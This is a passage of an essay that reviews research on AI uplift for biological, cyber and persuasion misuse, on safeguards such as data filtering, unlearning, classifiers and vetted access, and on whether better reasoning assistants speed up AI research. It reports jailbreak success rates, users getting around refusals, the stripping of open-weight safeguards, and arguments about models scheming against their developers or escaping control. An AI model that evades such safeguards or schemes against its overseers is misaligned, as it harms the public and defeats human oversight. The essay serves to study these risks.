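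Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, which together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Participants got safety training but no teaching in laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

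The main measure was whether people finished the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. They also grew the cells about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

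Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubling their chance of success.

The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters also overestimated the success rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction.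 Their combined forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial is thus good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but it does little to rule out a moderate effect.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The usual explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, know-how that people get only from practice. Some of the trial's data fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly.

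But the models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, so although the AI group ordered supplies sooner than the internet group, it was no more likely to order the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that frequent incorrect advice was a barrier too, not just lack of tacit knowledge. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

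Better models would change little if the main obstacle was poor hands-on skill, but they might remove the obstacle if it was bad advice. The same improvement would make an assistant more useful to an honest biologist, so here the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their claim seems to conflict with a trial in which about 94% of novices failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory and all the materials provided. However, somebody determined to cause harm could practise for much longer.

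He would also face obstacles that the trial left out. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path, since an attacker must still obtain materials, test what he makes and find a way to release it. She adds that nobody has a good way to test the whole path.

### Larger gains on a computer

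The effect of AI help is much easier to detect in work done on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from 2025. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

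Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, experts scored 22%, and novices with only the internet scored 5%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

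Participants said they valued explanations and information most, and only 12% named error detection as the most useful kind of help. Their written answers suggest that error detection helped more than they thought. Access to AI made no clear difference to how often people explained things for themselves or did independent research, but it raised by 37 percentage points the share of answers in which someone corrected a major error. That estimate is rough, with an interval from 6 to 67 points, and it depends on an AI's reading of the answers. If it is right, the most important help was the kind the researcher with the masks got when her assistant noticed a contradiction.

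The AI made no difference on a long virology design problem. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that much of the AI's value on such a problem comes from finding the right source.

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, these results together suggest that uplift may be far greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The review also reports that AI agents beat the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. If robots take over more bench work, a novice's lack of manual skill may matter less.

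The newest trial is small and inconclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an exercise in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, rather than with the internet, to find out how much danger releasing Beam would add. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models, but nobody has yet published a trial on the scale of Hong's with models from 2026.

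### Users who already have training

Studies of novices may miss the people AI helps most. A trained biologist can ask sharper questions, notice a wrong answer and carry out a good one. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI has helped professional scientists in other studies but did little for the novices in their own. In Anthropic's own trial of Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with the model scored 0.64 on a planning exercise, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No published laboratory trial has measured uplift for people with this kind of training.

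Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London on the risk from organisations that already have laboratories. She says AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Digi24 also reports that in September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. One group was planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu virus might adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so it isn't possible to tell from the request alone what the person wants.

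The same article describes an alleged plot in India, in which police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn about making a poison. It is unclear whether the AI's answers helped them. Such cases show that people try to use AI to cause mass harm, but provide little evidence of how much it helps them.

### Where companies draw their lines

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In 2026 it also treated Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models, so ordinary products now reach this level of danger. In June it had said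 that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, though it fell short of CB-2.

Outsiders can check only part of this. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision, noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was from May, several models earlier.

These judgements seem to conflict with the laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit for novices from models a year older. Both could be right if newer models give better advice. Companies also set safeguards before they have proof, because a trial like Hong's takes months and the next model is released before it ends. A company's decision to treat a model as CB-1 is therefore weaker evidence than a measured effect.

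CB-1 depends mostly on domain knowledge and troubleshooting, while CB-2 depends on the conceptual reasoning that the research collaborator and the adviser need. OpenAI's tests show how close the helpful and dangerous uses of this reasoning are. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model reads about an unpublished biology experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 private results from seven academics to see whether the model could help researchers choose which ideas to test. A thinking assistant with that ability would be more useful. In another test, the model invents new computational methods for biology. OpenAI included it because open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous work that nobody has anticipated.

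OpenAI's cyber thresholds work similarly. A model is High if it removes important bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it has abilities like those OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, which can break into well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

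Hacking requires no laboratory work to slow a beginner down, so an assistant's advice produces results much more directly than in biology. The same skill also protects people. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, reports that new models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000% (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). This makes people safer only if defenders repair the flaws before attackers use them.

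Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, with thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was above 10%, even assuming governments and companies take practical precautions. These are opinions, and the category includes autonomous weapons and much else unrelated to thinking assistants, but the survey suggests that many specialists don't consider misuse a remote risk.

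### Changing people's minds

AI could also help a malicious person persuade others, such as an accomplice or an employee who controls access to something dangerous. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

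An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain how. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political questions with 19 models. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Personalising the message mattered less. The models persuaded mainly by including a lot of information in their replies, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

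Persuading a stranger to give money is very different from persuading him to help with mass murder, and neither study tested anything like the latter. Guerra lists whether AI could motivate someone to cause harm among the questions that are difficult to assess. For now, there is better evidence that AI can persuade people than that its persuasion could lead to catastrophe. Persuasion could still make the other kinds of misuse easier.

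### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Developers can try to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability by removing the relevant material from its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter that searches training text for terms linked to biological threats and passes the documents it finds to a classifier, a small model that selects which to remove. They then trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models trained on filtered text showed much less knowledge of the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers also tried to teach these models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by methods applied after training.

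Later work found similar results. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering text about weapons cut a model's accuracy on harmful questions by 33% relative to random guessing, without harming useful abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens preserved more of the related abilities than removing whole documents did. In their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. All these models were small compared with a commercial assistant, so it remains uncertain whether a model with much stronger reasoning could work out the missing knowledge.

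O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. This matters especially for thinking assistants, which search and read whatever their users give them, so developers would have to filter those sources as well as the training data. Developers also have to filter the training data before training starts, and doing so withholds the knowledge from vaccine researchers along with everyone else.

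### Removing knowledge afterwards

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, along with a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of such topics. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the method reduced accuracy on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%.

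Although the average loss was only one point, the model got much worse at ordinary questions in the nearby subjects of virology and computer security. The knowledge also often remains in the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that safeguards applied after training have generally withstood only a few dozen steps of retraining. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed durable unlearning as a research priority and described filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

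### Refusals, classifiers and vetted users

Companies that sell access to assistants mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop users from getting it out. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate classifiers that check questions and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested 10,000 attempts to get forbidden information out of a model. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the use of computing power by about 24%.

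An extra refusal for every 260 or so requests is a small burden on average, but the refusals fall mostly on people who work with pathogens or toxins. The protection also varies. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, though this was in 2025 and the models differed in how strictly they blocked biology. Some of the researchers in Anthropic's five cases found ways around a refusal. A determined person can keep trying, so a low success rate per attempt is not enough without account monitoring.

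These protections don't work once the model is published. RAND tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that their abilities were close to those of the leading commercial models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard on a closed assistant therefore only delays access to dangerous help, perhaps briefly, unless the developers of open models also filter their training data.

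The remaining method is to give dangerous abilities only to people the company has checked. Anthropic restricts direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. OpenAI limits Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its models through the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million in government funding and aims to speed up medicine as well as prevent weapons.

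Only unvetted users lose the capabilities a company withholds. No company has published figures on how many honest scientists its checks exclude or how many dangerous people they let through. Vetting should work best against anonymous novices and is weakest against trained users with real laboratories and plausible reasons for their requests, like those in Anthropic's five cases.

### Which abilities can developers separate?

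It seems an assistant could serve most users without narrow hazardous knowledge. A minister's adviser, for example, can discuss school closures and hospital beds without knowing how to build a virus. Here the overlap claim holds only in the sense that useful and dangerous capabilities arrive together, because filtering shows that developers could leave the hazardous knowledge out. The exception is the small group of people who work on dangerous pathogens, for whom vetted access is the more natural answer.

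General troubleshooting is different, because an assistant that can work out from a description why an experiment failed uses the same skill whatever the experiment is for. Removing that skill would ruin the assistant as a research collaborator, so here the useful capabilities do include some of the dangerous ones. Developers may still be able to keep the skill from being enough to cause mass harm, because an assistant that can troubleshoot but lacks specialist knowledge of a pathogen is much less help to someone trying to make it. This defence would weaken as models get better at working out facts they weren't taught.

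It is weaker again for code, because the hazardous part isn't a body of facts that a filter could remove. Finding a bug that crashes a program is nearly the same task as finding one that lets an intruder in, and a tool that reviews a hospital's software has to look for the same flaws an attacker would. Developers can withhold some of the last steps, such as writing a working attack, as OpenAI roughly does with the public version of Astra. They could also build assistants that are mediocre programmers. An economist who wants objections to her argument would hardly notice, but research collaborators who run simulations would, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models good at code.

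Persuasion may be the hardest ability to remove. Developers can choose not to train a model specifically to persuade, and Hackenburg's 2025 results suggest that this would make it considerably less persuasive. But the rest of the models' persuasive power came largely from producing relevant information quickly, which is also how a good assistant shows a user that her plan has a flaw.

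## Faster AI research as a side effect of better thinking tools

An assistant can contribute to a catastrophe even if it has no dangerous knowledge, never acts on its own and has only well-meaning users. Suppose developers build an excellent version of the mask researcher's assistant, filter out everything about pathogens, and sell it to the public. Some buyers train AI models for a living. The assistant spots a flaw in an engineer's training method before she spends a week of computing time on it, and her company's next model arrives slightly sooner. If thousands of engineers save a few hours a week this way, models that can escape control or help a poisoner also arrive sooner, and everyone else has less time to prepare.

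On this route the overlap claim is close to true by definition, because D is little more than the ability to help a researcher think. An optimist has to argue that the assistants speed up AI research only a little, or that they help people prepare more than they hasten the danger. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the strictest answer to the second argument. It holds that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence should regard speeding up public progress towards it as obviously bad. It allows exceptions, but holds that people accept them on far too little evidence.

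### Slop and the case for better reasoning

Demski, who wrote the explainer of Sahil's ideas, had argued for such an exception in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025). The argument started from a claim by John Wentworth, another safety researcher, that AI is more likely to kill everyone through slop than through scheming. Slop is AI output that looks sound but is subtly wrong or empty.

In Wentworth's story, a company builds an AI that can do much of its research. The company's alignment team, which tries to make AI pursue the aims people intend, asks this AI how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI gives a convincing answer that doesn't work. Nobody can test the answer, because building a superintelligence could be fatal. The company believes the answer and goes ahead.

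Demski found this plausible partly because of his own work. When he asked models for a proof, they repeatedly gave him circular arguments, and newer models fooled him for longer. He concluded that training was making models convincing faster than it made them truthful.

Demski therefore suggested that safety researchers work on making AI more "coherent", even though this looks like ordinary capabilities work. A coherent AI would use its knowledge wherever it is relevant, follow reasons instead of defending an answer it has already picked, and recognize the limits of its knowledge. It would also apply its understanding of human values to seemingly unrelated tasks, such as programming. Calibrated confidence (item 5) and conceptual reasoning (item 6) cover much of this, so he was in effect asking safety researchers to build better thinking assistants.

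He accepts that the work would speed up AI in general, but he objects to placing "safety" and "capabilities" on one scale and trying to maximise the gap. He thinks extinction would come after many mistakes, some by people and some by AI, and that less sloppy AI helps everyone make fewer of them. He compares the AI industry to an incautious teenager who keeps running near cliffs, and asks whether to give the teenager magic shoes that make him faster but also improve his eyesight, reactions and wisdom. Someone who wants him to reach adulthood should probably give him the shoes, while someone who mainly wants him to have as many teenage years as possible might not.

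Part of Demski's evidence is out of date. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) treats mathematics as a field that AI has already automated, and software can now check many proofs line by line. But the worry was always greatest where no such check exists, and METR's test-design exercise showed that the models of 2026 still do badly there.

### Objections about lost time

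One commenter on the post thought "AI that produces slop" was just another name for weak AI. The commenter argued that if a model's safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so there would be no runaway progress to worry about. Demski replied that people can quickly test an improvement's immediate effects but not its long-term ones. A developer can find out within days whether a change raises a model's scores, and can train the model on the result, but it takes far longer to learn whether the change will make models untrustworthy two generations later. A sloppy AI could therefore be good at finding improvements that work at first but bad at recognizing their long-term effects.

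The same commenter raised a stronger objection. On this view, today's AI can't form a correct understanding of complicated, unfamiliar subjects, and that inability is also the main obstacle to a dangerous superintelligence. Fixing it a day sooner would then bring the danger a day closer. The commenter argued that safety researchers who want less sloppy AI could instead wait six months for the companies to build it. Its benefits would come anyway, since nobody will reach superintelligence without solving the same problem.

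A second commenter guessed that the ratio was better, perhaps three days of progress on skills that help safety research for each day of progress towards danger. This ratio affects whether a project helps or harms safety. Suppose AI becomes able to help with safety research in month 24 and becomes dangerous in month 30, and its help multiplies the pace of safety research by m. By the time AI becomes dangerous, safety researchers will have done 24 + 6m months' worth of work at the old pace. If a project brings the helpful skills forward by three months and the dangerous ones by one, the total becomes 21 + 8m, which is larger whenever m is above 1.5. If it brings the dangerous skills forward by two months, m has to be above 3. If it brings both forward by three, the total is 21 + 6m, and the project does harm however large m is.

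By the same calculation, preparations that AI doesn't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty or building an inspectorate, lose a month even at the better rate of three to one. Research that one person has to do in sequence is a middle case. Ten new recruits can't do ten years of one person's thinking in a year, but a thinking assistant might shorten the work by speeding up that person's thinking.

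A third commenter argued that people would use the improved models for capabilities research as readily as for safety research, so everything would move faster and the world would have less time to react. The commenter granted that removing slop would take away one source of false confidence, but said that people who want reasons to race ahead already have plenty. Demski replied that the companies are racing anyway, and he would rather they did it with AI that reasons well.

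He concedes that his case depends on it being much better for an AI to say "I don't know" than to invent a convincing safety plan. If the leading companies are so confident that they would ignore their own AI's doubts, he agrees that sharing almost any useful insight with them is a bad idea. Events since then give limited reassurance that companies would listen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the industry to slow down on 12 September 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR was inside the company at the time, gathering the data that led it to conclude that Anthropic's development had become about twice as fast. If an executive's warning has so little visible effect on the pace, a model's warning might have less.

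### Bringing forward the skills that safety research needs

Other researchers have proposed more targeted versions of the plan. The plan is a form of differential development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want AI to become able to take over safety research earlier relative to when it reaches more dangerous milestones. They think an AI has to be broadly aligned, good at AI research, and good at messy conceptual questions to be trusted with the job. They would prefer people to hand over the work to less capable models, because those are safer, so they want to develop the necessary skills sooner without speeding up everything else. They acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

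Wei Dai wants AI with better strategic judgement. An AI that understood its own situation well might recognise that recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, is too dangerous because neither it nor its makers are good enough at alignment or philosophy. It might then persuade people to pause, or help them do it. Dai points out that this backfires if the AI is not aligned, because better strategy would help it take over.

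A project at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, aims to improve conceptual reasoning through elicitation, which means getting more useful work out of an existing model with prompts, software or light further training. This seems to be the least risky approach because it doesn't involve training a larger model.

Critics of these plans reply that many of the same weaknesses in models hold back both safety research and capabilities research. Models judge evidence poorly, handle vague questions badly and are unreliable where there is no known correct answer to check against. Fixing any of these would help a team designing a new training method as much as a team trying to detect deception. The critics grant that philosophy looks more useful for safety than for building models, but they doubt that anybody can make a model good at philosophy without also improving its reasoning about other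 messy problems.

They also think it is harder to make a model trustworthy than skilled. A model could be excellent at alignment research and still be sycophantic or dishonest, in which case nobody should hand the research over to it. Skill will probably come with scale, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee honesty. They therefore think the people working on conceptual reasoning would do more good by working directly on honesty, which has fewer side effects.

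Supporters sometimes answer that a small outside project is unlikely to speed up companies that spend billions. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. If a small project can make models much better at conceptual reasoning because the companies have neglected it, and conceptual reasoning helps to build AI, then the project would give the companies an improvement they had missed and could speed them up.

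The debate continued in late November 2026, when two LessWrong posts took opposite sides. The first argued for speeding up conceptual reasoning. It called faster scheming a much more important drawback than lost time, but predicted that safety would gain more than scheming would. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, predicts the opposite, arguing that current models are already somewhat misaligned and that the weaknesses the project would fix are largely what keeps them from scheming. A model that can't think clearly about its own aims and situation can't form a coherent plan against its developers. Meanwhile, people can get a lot of useful work out of it on narrower tasks, and williawa wants that period to last.

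Sahil also thinks early AI will be too disjointed to protect itself well, but he treats this as a reason to build ambitious assistants now, whereas williawa thinks a good enough assistant would eliminate the disjointedness. If williawa is right, item 6 leads to catastrophe through both faster research and loss of control. Nobody has tested this directly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a large scale while models were still weak at conceptual work, which suggests that this weakness doesn't prevent all dangerous behaviour, though it may still prevent long, patient deception.

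In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith is more hopeful than the critics. He thinks the main obstacle is that people often can't tell whether a piece of research is good. He takes some comfort from the fact that this slows down capabilities research too, which gives companies a strong reason to solve it. But capabilities researchers often have a score to improve, and a lot of alignment research, such as running experiments on how models generalise, resembles ordinary science, which people evaluate fairly well. Conceptual alignment research has neither advantage, because people can test it only by thinking about it, and experts disagree about which existing work is any good.

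Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of checking conceptual research. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how to catch a model that writes persuasive nonsense. This would need much less conceptual skill at the start than Greenblatt and Stastny's plan, but it needs time between the two stages, and Carlsmith thinks people may have to slow capabilities progress to get that time.

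Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who thinks alignment research is capabilities research. He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of crashes and fix one fault after another. If he is right, trying to separate the two is pointless because progress in one is by definition equal progress in the other, but there is also little to fear. The post replies with a story in which slow, dim demons enslave Decker, beat him when he errs and then plan to make millions of stronger copies of him. The demons can learn very little from his good behaviour under threat of beatings about what the copies would do.

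### Do gains in one kind of reasoning spread?

The critics' case assumes that better reasoning in one field carries over to others, and there is some evidence for this. Researchers have found that training a model on logic puzzles can also raise its scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The history of elicitation gives stronger reason to doubt that light-touch methods are safe. Users discovered that a model gave better answers when told to think step by step, which seemed harmless. Developers later trained this habit into models such as OpenAI's o1, and the resulting "reasoning models" were a big advance in general ability.

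In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives reasons to expect skills to spread much less from one field to another. He argues that models have improved mainly because companies buy enormous amounts of expert data for each separate skill. He describes job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes. A system that learned general reasoning from a few fields would not need separate data for each skill. If he is right, somebody could hire several hundred philosophers to make a model good at philosophy, and the model might learn philosophy and little else.

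Mathematics is the best candidate for a large gain that stayed fairly narrow. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the maker of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel says that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in any other field. Three years earlier, he had asked Sanderson whether an AI that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the medal to be just one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right. In METR's November evaluations, models with extraordinary mathematical ability still couldn't design a useful test of AI, which fits the same pattern.

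This shows only that skill on questions with an answer key carries over poorly to questions without one. The plan to speed up safety research depends on whether skill on questions without an answer key would carry over to capabilities research, and no published case settles that. There is reason to fear it would. AI companies already have plenty of help with work that a computer can score, and their researchers say AI still lacks research taste, which is mostly conceptual reasoning.

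A narrow gain might also spread beyond the group that made it. Patel cites a finding by the research group Epoch that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He attributes this to how easily rivals can copy skills by training on another model's public answers. A safety group that released a model with much better conceptual reasoning should expect others to have something similar within the year.

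### Which tools to build, and whether to share them

Many useful tools would hardly affect the pace of AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by the research organisation Forethought, divide applications of AI by how close they are to AI research. Software that helps people negotiate is peripheral. Such software could shorten the time to very powerful AI by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investors, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from building models. They expect these effects to be small and to matter less than whatever good the tool does.

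Tools that automate research are different because methods developed for one field may help automate another. For these tools, they say, people should weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if overall progress were a little slower. They expect going without such tools to become more harmful as AI drives more of what happens in the world. The adviser to a health minister fairly clearly belongs with the negotiation software, while the research collaborator belongs with the tools that automate research, even if its builders intended it only for safety work.

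Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that such work may be futile, because companies will build whatever sells and improving models will soon make today's specialized software obsolete. They conclude that people should pick tools the market neglects, or aim for a head start at a crucial moment. The same reasoning implies that the harm is limited, because if the market would have produced a similar assistant a year later, building it now speeds up AI research for only that year.

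Suppose a dangerous kind of AI is 36 months away and better assistants make AI research 5% faster. If nothing else would have provided that speedup, the dangerous AI arrives after about 34.3 months, leaving people about seven fewer weeks to prepare. If the market would have provided the same speedup a year later anyway, they lose about two and a half weeks. Whether that matters depends on what else the assistants do in the meantime.

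Builders of such tools also disagree about whether to give them away. The most detailed exchange was between someone who had built an interface for steering a language model by hand, much like the cyborgists' Loom, and a critic who thought releasing it would do net harm. The builder argued that while models can do much more with the best possible interface than with the usual one, politicians and the public underestimate AI because they only see it through a chat window. In the builder's view, good open tools would close this gap early and start the serious argument about danger sooner. The builder also claimed that alignment work is mostly reading, writing and thinking, whereas capabilities work is mostly coding, for which excellent tools already exist.

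The critic was not certain but thought that publicity about a powerful technology does more harm by inspiring people to build it than good by frightening them, since one capable enough developer could kill everyone. The critic therefore argued that a good interface, like a good insight about AI, should reach safety researchers first and the public late or never, because each month of delay is useful even if everyone finds out eventually. The builder partly agreed, having come to see that users' experiments can feed back into the models, and cited the step-by-step trick and o1 as an example. He said he would release a tool only if it overwhelmingly favoured alignment, and later decided that his did.

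His distinction between thinking work and coding work was reasonable at the time but is weaker now. Once agents write most of the code, the people who build AI spend more of their day deciding what to try and judging the results, and a thinking assistant helps with both. A tool that mostly helps people think might have favoured alignment in 2024 but might favour it much less in 2026. Companies face the same dilemma about sharing as the two people in that exchange. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended redacting much of METR's evidence about the company, partly because he said publishing it risked giving others a roadmap for going faster.

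### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Until recently, nobody outside the AI companies could say whether AI help made AI progress noticeably faster, and the companies' own figures are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI said, based on its own measurements, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

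AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress much. If Claude instantly did tasks that used to take 26% of everyone's time at Anthropic, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast.

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, judged that this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from other figures in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was therefore accurate by its own central estimate, but gave readers little indication of how close that estimate was to two.

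The first outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and saw the scores of its unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level.

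METR's benchmark estimate of Anthropic's speedup in improving its models is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the recent growth look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate improvement in the kind of thinking that an adviser or a safety researcher needs.

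Staff gave much larger numbers in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. A faster worker may still have to wait for computers, for colleagues or for an experiment to finish.

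Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who found the study insufficiently rigorous or thought that spending on computing power explained the growth. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out a contribution from cheaper or more plentiful experiments.

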